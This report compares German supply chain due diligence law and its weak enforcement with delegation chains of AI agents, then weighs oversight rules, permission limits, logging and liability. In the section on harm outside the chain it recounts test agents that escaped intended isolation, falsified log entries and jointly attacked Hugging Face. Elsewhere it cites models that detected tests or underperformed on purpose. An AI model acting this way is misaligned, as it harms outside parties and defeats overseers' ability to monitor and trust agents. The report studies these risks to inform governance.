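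According to taz, the supermarket chain Aldi paid compensation to the Costa Rican workers, which it had never done before. These accounts show that such results are possible, but they come from people who used the Act and organisations that support it, so they may not be typical. Schufft himself concludes that the Act has so far had its most direct effect in companies' own operations.

A 2024 study of cocoa, summarised by the research service, predicted no direct improvement for farmers at the start of the chain in the short or medium term. It identified changes mainly at German companies and their direct suppliers, many of which are not located where the cocoa grows. Another study, on the Democratic Republic of Congo, described informal work, armed conflict and a lack of European buyers at the start of the chain, none of which a German due diligence law can change.

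### BAFA's checks, and no fines

BAFA carried out 851 checks on its own initiative in 2024, according to a Bundestag paper citing BAFA's annual report. If each check concerned a different company, BAFA checked about one in six of the roughly 5,200 companies covered. ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025) reports that BAFA rated most companies' implementation as good or very good.

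The rating is hard to reconcile with Systain's finding that most companies reported no violations, unless BAFA was mainly checking whether the required systems existed. A company could do well by that standard without knowing anything about its mills. BAFA did more in individual cases. For example, it intervened after reports of high arsenic levels near a Moroccan cobalt mine that supplies a German car maker, and measures to limit the pollution apparently followed immediately.

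*German Government Follows Up On Promise To Change German Supply Chain Act* (Beninca, 2025) reports that BAFA, the authority that enforces the Act, had imposed no fines by 4 September 2025. In the cost example of the retailer and the mill, even rare inspections made ignorance expensive, but only because fines followed. BAFA's checks in 2024 were frequent enough to have that effect, but it fined nobody. Companies may still have feared a fine until September 2025, because they could not know how strict BAFA would become.

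That fear largely lost its basis in the autumn of 2025. In late September the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to concentrate on serious cases. WPK's *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* explains that BAFA also had to stop reviewing company reports, drop all proceedings over the nine of thirteen offences that the pending amendment would abolish, and open no new ones over them. Those nine include failing to analyse an indirect supplier, so the retailer that ignores a warning about the mill now has little to fear at that stage.

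For the remaining offences, BAFA announced on 1 October 2025 that it would impose fines only for violations that are particularly serious in extent, scope or irreversibility. Roßbach (2025), in *What’s new German Supply Chain Act?*, adds that a company without remedial measures or a plan for them may meet this test. He also thinks a missing risk analysis should remain punishable as a failure of prevention in the broadest sense, but this is difficult to reconcile with a bill that deletes the separate offence. Schufft quotes a narrower version of the instruction, which makes fines a last resort where grave human rights violations have already occurred. Under that version, a retailer that knew about the locked exits might escape a fine until somebody was hurt.

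BAFA also has fewer people for the work. Its supply chain department has 101 posts, but only 83 were filled in the summer of 2026 and only 38 of those staff were enforcing the Act, according to ZDFheute. Two people were running all eight units. In an internal letter, the economics ministry welcomed the department's staff being used in other areas. The broadcaster also reported that there were no new fine proceedings, and people familiar with the authority told it of pressure to close existing cases. It therefore seems unlikely that BAFA has issued a first fine since September 2025, though an older case could in theory have led to one.

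### Paperwork or preparation

Critics of the Act conclude from this record that a law focused on direct suppliers produced paperwork and excessive caution. They say companies sent forms to harmless suppliers, bought software, found hardly any violations, and in some cases left difficult countries. Supporters conclude that in the same years companies gained the staff, supplier records and complaints procedures needed to examine a mill or a farm.

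The questionnaires, the surveys on withdrawal and the customs study fit the first reading, although the customs study covers companies that had not yet built anything. The new human rights officers, the central purchasing records and the cases in which a complaint led to back pay support the second reading. Complaints procedures that receive reports from indirect suppliers' workers were usually set up, or at least improved, because of the Act.

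No company was found to have discovered harm at an indirect supplier on its own. Critics can say that all the systems missed what mattered most, and supporters can reply that the law did not require companies to look there. The supporters' reply is fair, but it implies that nobody has yet tested whether companies' new capacity works at deeper tiers without a complaint.

Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg* reports that 17 trade associations called for the Act's suspension in January 2026 because abolishing the reports would bring no noticeable relief while the due diligence and documentation duties remained. The government's estimate that abolishing the reports would save about EUR 800 per company supports their argument. Most of the cost therefore lies in the due diligence and the records of it. The associations' statement does not separate the two, so the cost it describes would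 include both an audit at a garment factory and a thousand identical forms.

If the Act did build capacity, companies are already losing some of it. Experts told Schufft that companies had cut posts and paused measures in their supply chains because they expected the law to become weaker. When the Directive's duties begin in July 2029, companies still covered may have to hire and train new staff for scoping that their previous staff could have done.

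## How far do chains of AI agents resemble supply chains?

Suppose the coat retailer decides to inspect the weaving mill, and an employee asks an AI agent to book the inspector's trip. If that agent passes work to other companies' agents, the retailer is the operator of a delegation chain.

### Booking a trip to the mill

The chain might run like this:

1. The employee gives the travel agent, software that the retailer rents from a travel company, the inspector's name, the dates and a limit of EUR 1,500.
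2. The travel agent picks a flight for EUR 1,180 and asks a payment agent from a second vendor to pay for it.
3. The payment agent sends the inspector's name and route to a fraud-check agent from a third vendor and asks whether the payment looks suspicious.
4. The fraud-check agent reports a low risk. The payment agent pays the airline and returns a receipt, and the travel agent sends the employee the ticket.

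The employee has no reason to know that the fraud-check agent exists, but the agent's vendor now holds the inspector's itinerary. If the itinerary leaked, the mill could learn when the inspector was coming and unlock its fire exits just for the visit.

### What A2A shows and hides

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a set of rules that lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. It aims to spare businesses from building a custom connection for each pairing, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which hosted the project at the time, reported in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that more than 150 organisations support it.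 That figure does not measure how often agents pass work between companies.

Before sending any work, the travel agent can read the payment agent's Agent Card, a file that the vendor publishes at a fixed web address. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give the agent's name, version, address and skills, among other things. The vendor's name and a digital signature are optional, and no field lists the other agents it relies on. A signature can show that nobody has altered the card, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that it does not show that the card's claims are true or safe. The card is like a supplier's answers to a questionnaire in that respect.

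Once the travel agent sends its request, it normally receives a task with an identification number and a status, such as "working", "completed" or "failed". The payment agent can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation. When it finishes, it returns the result, here a receipt.

The rest is hidden by design, because one of the protocol's guiding principles is "opaque execution", under which agents work together without sharing their plans or tools. Ghumare adds that the client does not get the other agent's memory or model either, and that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. While the task is "working", the travel agent cannot tell whether the payment agent is checking for fraud itself or waiting for another company's agent. The payment agent could disclose this, because messages and results have room for extra data, but the core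 protocol does not require it to.

Opacity lets companies combine their agents without revealing how they built them, an advantage that A2A's new host, the Agentic AI Foundation, emphasises on its page *Agent2Agent (A2A)*. A garment maker might give a similar reason for not naming its mills. But opacity also makes it harder to verify work and assign liability, according to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), so companies that use A2A for serious work will need better records than the protocol guarantees.

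### Five features compared

| Feature | Supply chain | Agent chain | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Each buyer has a contract with its own supplier | Neighbouring vendors may have contracts, but A2A does not need them | Partly |
| Leverage | Depends largely on the buyer's share of the orders | Also depends on who grants access to money, data and systems | Partly |
| Visibility | Buyers often see little beyond their direct suppliers | Agents see little beyond the agents they call | Yes, for now |
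| Speed | Links often last for months or years | Links can last for seconds | No |
| Complaints | Workers notice the harm but may not know the buyer | Often nobody watches the harm happen, and its victims may not know which agent caused it | Partly |

### Contracts and leverage

In the travel example, the contracts probably closely resemble those for the coats. The retailer contracts with the travel company, which contracts with the payment vendor, which contracts with the fraud-check vendor. The fraud-check vendor is then as many contracts away from the retailer as the cotton farm is.

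But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between organisations outside the protocol. An agent could find another company's agent card online and send it a task, even if the agent's own vendor has never negotiated anything with that company. A mill, by contrast, would hardly ship cloth without agreeing a price. Where agents work together under at most one side's standard terms, there is no negotiated contract through which to pass on a buyer's code of conduct, so the cascade stops.

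A2A also does not pass on the operator's limits. The payment agent can check that a request comes from the travel agent, but the request does not show that the retailer capped the trip at EUR 1,500. Separate payment protocols can close this gap. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns the user's authorisation into a signed mandate for a particular transaction. The mandate would protect the retailer's money but not the inspector's data.

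A retailer that books 200 trips a year has about as much commercial influence over a payment vendor as over a mill from which it buys 1 per cent of the cloth. But the agents need the retailer's permission to spend its money, whereas a farm doesn't need its permission to grow cotton. The operator can make such permissions narrow and temporary. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to USD 50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses automatically. The retailer could authorise EUR 1,500 until Friday evening and withdraw the permission on Thursday if something looked wrong. Cutting off a travel agent also does less damage than suspending a garment maker, since it usually does little more than delay a trip.

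Cutting off an agent has limits of its own:

- Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client can ask an agent to cancel a task, but success is not guaranteed. The airline may already have the money.
- An agent may have access by several routes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, in which cutting one link leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as another valid route remains. If the fraud-check agent also serves a hotel agent that the retailer has authorised, it stays connected.
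- *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists delegation records that survive the passage from one system to another as an open problem. It also calls for tests of how agents behave when their authority is out of date.

The fraud-check agent also needs little permission from the retailer, because it works with data that the payment agent already has. Once an agent has a copy of an itinerary, nobody can revoke that copy. An operator therefore has more leverage over what distant agents can do with its accounts than over how their vendors behave.

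### What records could add

Each party in either kind of chain sees mainly its neighbours, but software, unlike blended cotton, can carry a record of every hand-over. *AIP* (2026) proposes a digital token that grows by one block each time an agent passes authority on. Each block takes 340 to 380 bytes, so ten hand-overs would add less than four kilobytes. In a trial with several agents, the tokens accounted for 0.086 per cent of the total running time. They also withstood all 600 simulated attacks, though both results were reported by the tokens' designers. Investigating the mill in the earlier example cost EUR 20,000, whereas the overhead of these tokens is so small that it would hardly be a reason not to investigate a chain of agents.

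Practice is well behind this proposal. According to *AI Identity* (2026), today's standards work well for a single hand-over, as when a user gives an app limited access to an account. At the third or fourth hand-over, no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to do what, and the proposed remedies are not yet in production. The fraud-check agent in the travel example is already at the third hand-over. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) counts four official example extensions for A2A, one for tracing and none for governance.

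Ghumare reports in the second part of his guide that developers complain about patchy records, since each layer of such a system keeps its own. Under the A2A specification, the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in a task's history. A complete record of the trip would require three vendors to keep honest records and agree to share them.

### Links that last seconds

Chains of AI agents could change more often than supply chains. A garment maker might change its mill between seasons, while an AI travel agent could choose a different payment agent for every booking, with each link ending when the task does. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) draws a similar contrast between delegation chains and legal contracts, because the chains exist while software is running and the system evaluates them continuously.

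Agent chains can also grow quickly. If every agent hands work to three others and each hand-over takes a second, there will be 120 more agents after four seconds (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). The Directive's five-year review cycle would be useless here, and even a daily review would come long after those agents had finished.

Software can make up for part of this, because an operator can set a rule once and have the system apply it at every hand-over, whereas no auditor could check 120 factories in four seconds. *Overlaying Governance* includes an optional limit on how many times agents may pass authority on. If the retailer allowed one onward step, the travel agent could authorise the payment agent, but the payment agent could authorise no other agent. This limit covers only actions that need authorisation from that system, so it might not stop the payment agent from sending the inspector's name to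 the fraud-check agent.

### Who could complain

Weavers in a factory can witness a locked exit. Nobody works inside an AI agent's fraud check, so there may be no witness if the agent starts to block every traveller with a ticket to Karachi.

The people harmed by a chain of AI agents are often at the operator's end. A blocked inspector can call the retailer's travel desk, which most weavers in a supply chain cannot do. But the travel desk may learn only that the payment failed, and the travel company may know no more. An Agent Card has no field for a complaints address and the vendor's name is optional, so even someone who found the right card might not know whom to write to. People outside the chain have no travel desk to call.

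An agent can reject a task, and a vendor could program it to report tasks that look harmful. A recent case gives some reason to doubt that agents will warn people about each other without such programming.

### Harm outside the chain

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

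The agents all worked for one company in a test that asked them to break into software, and many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Ordinary booking agents from competing vendors would have less reason to cooperate, so the case is weak evidence of how often similar incidents will happen in commerce.

It does show that delegation can arise without anyone arranging it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. No contract or authorised task connected them. A diagram of the delegations OpenAI had approved would have shown separate agents working alone and would not have included Hugging Face.

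Garment makers that secretly subcontract coats create a similar blind spot, but the hidden workshop still receives its order from the retailer's own supplier, and an investigator can trace the coats from one to the other. In the July case, tracing the assignments that people had given would not have led an investigator from one agent to the next.

The case also shows how hard logs can be to use. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than an operator would normally get from another vendor. They spent six days at OpenAI and about USD 400,000 in free computing credits, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators saw this only on a small scale. At ten seconds per message, one person would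 need about 24 eight-hour days to read them all, nearly five times as long as the agents took to send them.

Other agents did not make up for the lack of human readers. Of 533 agents that were already in contact before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The attack began on 11 July. Withdrawing access worked, but it was the victim, Hugging Face, that did it, by cutting off access to its systems on 13 July.

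## How far should people oversee agents hired by other agents?

People cannot check every agent in a long delegation chain, so an operator has to choose which ones to look at. The three supply chain laws suggest four rules for choosing:

- Direct agents only. The operator oversees the agents it hired and nothing further down. None of the three laws clearly stops there, although AFEP, the association of large French companies, reads the French law that way.
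- Warning signs. The operator oversees its direct agents and adds a deeper one when something suggests a problem there, as under the German Act.
- Greatest risk. The operator scans the whole chain and examines the agents that could do the most harm, at any depth, as under the Directive.
- Regular use. The operator covers every agent that the chain uses regularly, at any depth, as on the wide reading of the French law.

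Legislators did not write these laws for chains of AI agents, so the four rules, the review counts and the preferences between the rules are all inferences from supply chain law.

### A chain of 155 agents

Suppose the coat retailer runs its own planning agent to get the winter coats from the port to the shops. It hires five agents from outside vendors, for freight, customs, storage, insurance and payments. Each of these hires five more, and each of those hires another five, which makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 hired agents. The planning agent belongs to the retailer, like its warehouse, so the five agents it hires are equivalent to direct suppliers.

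Most of the 155 agents only compare prices or fill in forms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for stricter control of irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. Four agents in the chain can do such tasks. The payment agent, at the first level, sends money to hauliers. At the third level, one agent buys dollars for the shipping line, one emails the retailer's suppliers, and one deletes old shipping records. Another company has complained that the deletion agent erased the wrong files.

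Suppose also that the chain uses the same 60 agents, including the payment and deletion agents, for every shipment and picks the other 95 afresh each time. A review means that, before an agent starts work, a person checks what it may do, who runs it and how it performed in tests.

| Rule | Reviews | Irreversible agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agents only | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Warning signs | 6 | 2 of 4 |
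| Greatest risk | 4 | 4 of 4, if permissions are visible at every depth |
| Regular use | 60 | 2 of 4 |
| Review everything | 155 | 4 of 4 |

If the retailer reviews only its direct agents, it misses three of the four, because an agent's depth in the chain is a poor guide to what it can do. Under the warning rule, it also reviews the deletion agent, but only because another company has already lost files. A weaver can report a locked exit months before a fire, but when an agent takes a single irreversible action, there may be no warning before the damage.

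The risk rule gives the best result with the fewest reviews, but only if the retailer can see what all 155 agents are allowed to do. If it can see only the first level's permissions, it will review the payment agent and miss the risky agents at lower levels. If it treats every agent with unknown permissions as risky, it will have to review 151 agents.

Reviewing all 155 agents could protect the retailer less than carefully reviewing the four riskiest. At ten minutes per agent, one person would need about 26 hours to review them all for each shipment, compared with 40 minutes for the four. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue: people who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them without checking properly.

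### Agents used only once

The regular-use rule doesn't cover the currency agent or the email agent because the chain picks new ones for each shipment, perhaps whichever are cheapest that day. In supply chains, a similar rule wouldn't cover a workshop that sews scarves for a single Christmas season.

The gap grows with time. Over ten shipments, the retailer would make 60 reviews under the regular-use rule, provided the vendors did not change the regularly used agents, and would miss 20 one-off agents that can do irreversible things. Under the risk rule, it would review the payment and deletion agents once each and the two new agents for each shipment. That is 22 reviews, and it would miss no agent that can do irreversible things.

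Regular use is still a sensible reason to check an agent. If a storage agent overcharges by EUR 10 on each of a thousand pallets, the loss is EUR 10,000, but a scan of permissions would rank the agent low because it does nothing irreversible.

The rule also needs agents with stable identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in their draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. If the identity changes with each task, every agent looks new. Tomašev and colleagues describe attackers who create many seemingly unrelated identities, and a vendor could do the same to stay below any threshold for regular use.

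### What counts as known when nobody reads the logs

The warning rule depends on what the operator knows, and agents can record much of what they do. But if each of the 155 agents writes 50 log lines per shipment, one person reading a line every ten seconds would need more than 21 hours to read the logs for one shipment, so most of the lines will go unread.

If the law treated the retailer as knowing only what a person had read, the retailer would have an incentive to leave agents' logs unread, just as a company may have an incentive not to ask about its mills. But treating the retailer as knowing every line as soon as an agent wrote it would impose a duty it could not meet and give it a good reason to keep fewer logs.

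The German test of substantiated knowledge suggests something in between, because it counts unopened complaints and asks what a competent employee would have thought possible. By inference, an operator should count as knowing:

- any warning that an agent or a monitoring system has sent it, opened or not
- any outside complaint that lets it identify an agent or a transaction in its chain
- whatever a routine automated search of the logs would have found about agents that can take irreversible actions
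- the fact that a required log is missing or altered, which should itself count as a warning sign

Tomašev and colleagues describe monitoring that would fit this division. Agents could publish standard events, such as a warning that they are running out of resources, and offer a feed with four levels of detail, from a sign that the agent is running to its full internal state. The retailer could count itself as knowing about an event once it arrives, and keep the detailed feeds, and the duty to search them, for the few risky agents.

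The search should also combine different agents' logs, because entries that look fine alone can show a problem when read together. For example, one agent's log might include an order to delete a folder, while another's shows that the customs office still needs it.

A vendor's own logs are harder to deal with, because the retailer does not control them and could stay ignorant by never asking for access. To prevent this, the rule would have to require operators to secure access to the logs of any agent that can take irreversible actions before that agent starts work. Even then, logs can mislead. The METR investigators found entries that agents had falsified, and Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intentions, but do not answer.

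### Permissions that shrink at each step

A buyer passes its code of conduct up the supply chain by contract, and any business along the way can fail to pass it on. With agents, software could pass on permission limits instead. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent may do only what both its own role and the permissions of the agent that hired it allow. If the freight agent may only read shipping records, an agent it hires to tidy them cannot delete any, even if the hired agent's role normally allows it. The surrounding infrastructure works out the overlap, so no agent sets its own limits.

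The proposal adds a "delegation budget" with six ceilings, set at the start, that can fall along the chain but never rise:

- how many times agents may hand work on
- how much damage the chain could do in total
- how many irreversible effects it may have
- how sensitive the data may be
- how far agents may combine actions across different domains
- how much computing may cost

If the retailer set the depth ceiling at two, it would lose the 125 agents at the third level, including three of the four that can take irreversible actions. But it might then have no way to buy its dollars. A ceiling on irreversible actions is more precise. The retailer could allow ten for the whole shipment, and the infrastructure would block the eleventh.

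Unlike a contract clause, such a limit holds whether or not each intermediary cooperates, but it has to be set sensibly at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that some systems let an AI model choose the initial permissions, while cryptography only keeps later agents from widening them. If the model grants too much, the system will let later agents have the same excessive permissions. A limit also works only where the service that holds the money or the records checks it. An agent that sends emails from its own vendor's server, for example, can do so without the retailer's permission.

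Two other proposals address who may approve further delegation. *Overlaying Governance* allows a delegation to depend on several approvals, for example from two out of three people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may be good at a task but unable to judge whether another agent is trustworthy, so it may have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer of permissions before hiring one. When the stakes are high, they would limit access to the duration of the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval first.

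### Linking an agent to a person

A supplier who receives a strange email from the third-level agent needs to know whose agent sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outsiders be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which human user it acts for, and whether that user gave it the necessary permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a lasting identity for the agent, separate from the user's. The paper uses "recursive delegation" to mean an agent passing on part of a task with part of its authority. *Provable Authority* refers to an earlier proposal that each running AI system carry an identifier linked to an accountable party.

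In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The planned project would link agents to specific users, record what agents do and track where their data come from. It would start with agents inside companies, where organisations have more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to begin, and the German Act similarly puts its strictest duties on a company's own business. But the third-level agents in the retailer's chain are mostly unknown external agents, so the project would initially do little about them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, is due to speak about the next steps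 on 10 November 2026.

### Testing, complaints and liability

For AI agents, independent tests would replace audits. A tester could run the deletion agent a thousand times on copies of old records without warning its vendor, which no auditor can do with a mill. But models can behave differently when tested, as factory managers can during inspections. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed. A vendor could also replace the model after the test, so a certificate should name the version tested and lapse when the vendor changes the model.

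For agents further down the chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the agents it hires and send a signed summary to its own client. The retailer would then check how well its direct agents monitor others, and a trusted third party would certify the method. This saves work, but RINA certified the Ali Enterprises factory through a similar chain, even though only its local partner had visited. For the four agents whose actions can't be undone, the retailer would do better to pay for direct tests.

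The complaints procedure would become a reporting channel open to people outside the chain, such as the supplier with the strange email. Judging by the German Act and the Directive, it should accept reports about agents at any depth. The retailer could put the channel's address on every email and payment its chain sends, so that people could report a problem without first tracing the chain. A channel shared by many operators would help when the sender's identity is missing.

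Agents could report problems too, but they should not be the main source of reports. According to Tomašev and colleagues, today's systems generally comply with any request that does not trigger a firm prohibition, and may be reluctant to challenge it. A harmful plan can also go unnoticed if someone splits it into harmless-looking tasks. Once a report proves correct, Tomašev and colleagues want a way to withdraw the offending agent's credentials and apply the response throughout the chain.

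Under the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, liability for a loss follows the contracts. If a third-level agent causes the retailer a loss, the retailer claims against its direct vendor, which claims against the next one. The framework also includes a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent owns nothing, so in practice its vendor would have to accept the responsibility. With a firebreak at the first level, the freight vendor would have to cover the retailer's whole loss from an agent two levels further down, even if it couldn't recover anything from the next vendor.

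None of this helps an outsider, such as a supplier whose bank details the email agent sends to a stranger, because the supplier has no contract with the agent's vendor. Supply chain law suggests that operators should be liable to outsiders when their own carelessness contributed to the harm. It also shows the danger of making operators liable whatever precautions they take, since their own logs may then mainly help whoever sues them. Liability should therefore depend on whether the operator scanned the chain, set limits and kept records.

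Tomašev and colleagues also warn against placing people in a chain merely to absorb the blame for outcomes they have no real control over. An employee who has to approve 155 agents in an afternoon would be in that position.

### Sub-processors in data protection law

EU data protection law already regulates such chains when they involve personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor works for the processor. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it hires a sub-processor.

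The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the EU's data protection authorities, explains the rules in EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). The controller can give its authorisation in two ways:

- With a specific authorisation, it names the sub-processor, the activity and the period. If it does not answer a request in time, the answer is no.
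- With a general authorisation, it approves a list and must have enough time to object to later changes.

The EDPB expects controllers to have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain available at all times, whatever the risk. They need this to answer people who ask who has their data, to react quickly to a leak, and to reach the next firm if one in the middle becomes insolvent or stops replying. The initial processor must supply the information without being asked. But how thoroughly controllers check each processor may vary with the risk. They do not have to read every contract in the chain routinely, but they make the final decision on each sub-processor.

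If the fraud-check vendor handles the itinerary for the inspector's trip to the mill on the retailer's behalf, the retailer would have to know that the vendor exists. But a payment or fraud-check firm may decide for itself how to use the data, and it would then be a controller in its own right.

These rules fit badly with agents that choose each other within seconds. An agent could pick from a list that the retailer approved last month, but it could hardly add a new vendor in the middle of a booking and still leave the retailer time to object. Waiting for objections gives the controller a real choice, though some developers will see the delay as a defect in the law.

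Combining the supply chain rules works better than using any of the four alone, because the combination provides the visibility that the risk rule needs. This suggests that an operator should know every agent's name and permissions, limit what each can do, and have people review the few that could cause irreversible harm, along with any other agent that draws a credible warning. In the winter coat example, software would keep 155 entries and a person would review four agents, which already include the one with the complaint.

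### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of such a system and any third party that supplies AI systems, models, tools, services or components for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

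The retailer's shipping chain is probably not high-risk, so Article 25 would not apply to it. But if a vendor sold the retailer an agent that ranks job applicants, and that agent asked another company's agent to check references, the vendor would need a written agreement with the other company. If the agent found a reference checker online and used it before there was an agreement, the vendor would be in breach, at least on a natural reading.

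The article's reach is less clear one step further down. If the reference checker calls a third company's agent, that agent is arguably also a service "used" in the high-risk system, but the article does not mention suppliers' suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real AI value chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles set out in the Act.

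The retailer could become a provider itself if it used a general office agent to rank applicants, because that would change the agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

Article 25 does not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the July 2026 amendments postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

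### The case against the comparison

Supply chain laws protect the people who make the goods, but much of the harm in an agent chain falls on the operator, which already has good reason to prevent it. A retailer will try to stop an agent from wasting its money even if no law requires it to. The argument for a legal duty is strongest where outsiders bear the harm, such as a supplier whose bank details leak.

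Another objection is that operators should guard resources instead of overseeing agents. *Overlaying Governance* argues that it is difficult to restrict everything an agent might do, but easier to restrict its access to resources. If the retailer's bank refuses any payment above EUR 5,000 without a signature, the limit applies whether the request comes from the first level or the thirtieth. For the retailer's own accounts and records, this works better than any of the four rules. It does not cover copies of data that other vendors already hold, or actions that agents take with their vendors' own accounts.

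Counting agents can also be misleading because many may run on the same few models, whereas a cotton farm and a button factory usually fail separately. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this dependence could turn one fault into a cascade. If the 155 agents ran on three models, a flaw in one model might affect about fifty agents at once. A review of each agent's permissions would not reveal that risk, so the operator would also need to know which model each agent uses.

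Agent chains most resemble supply chains when an intermediary wants to hide its supplier from its client. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent's owner, like the garment maker, may want to do this. The GDPR does not leave that choice to the intermediary when personal data are involved. Anyone writing a general rule for agent chains would have to decide whether the same should apply when an agent can spend money, delete records or write to strangers.
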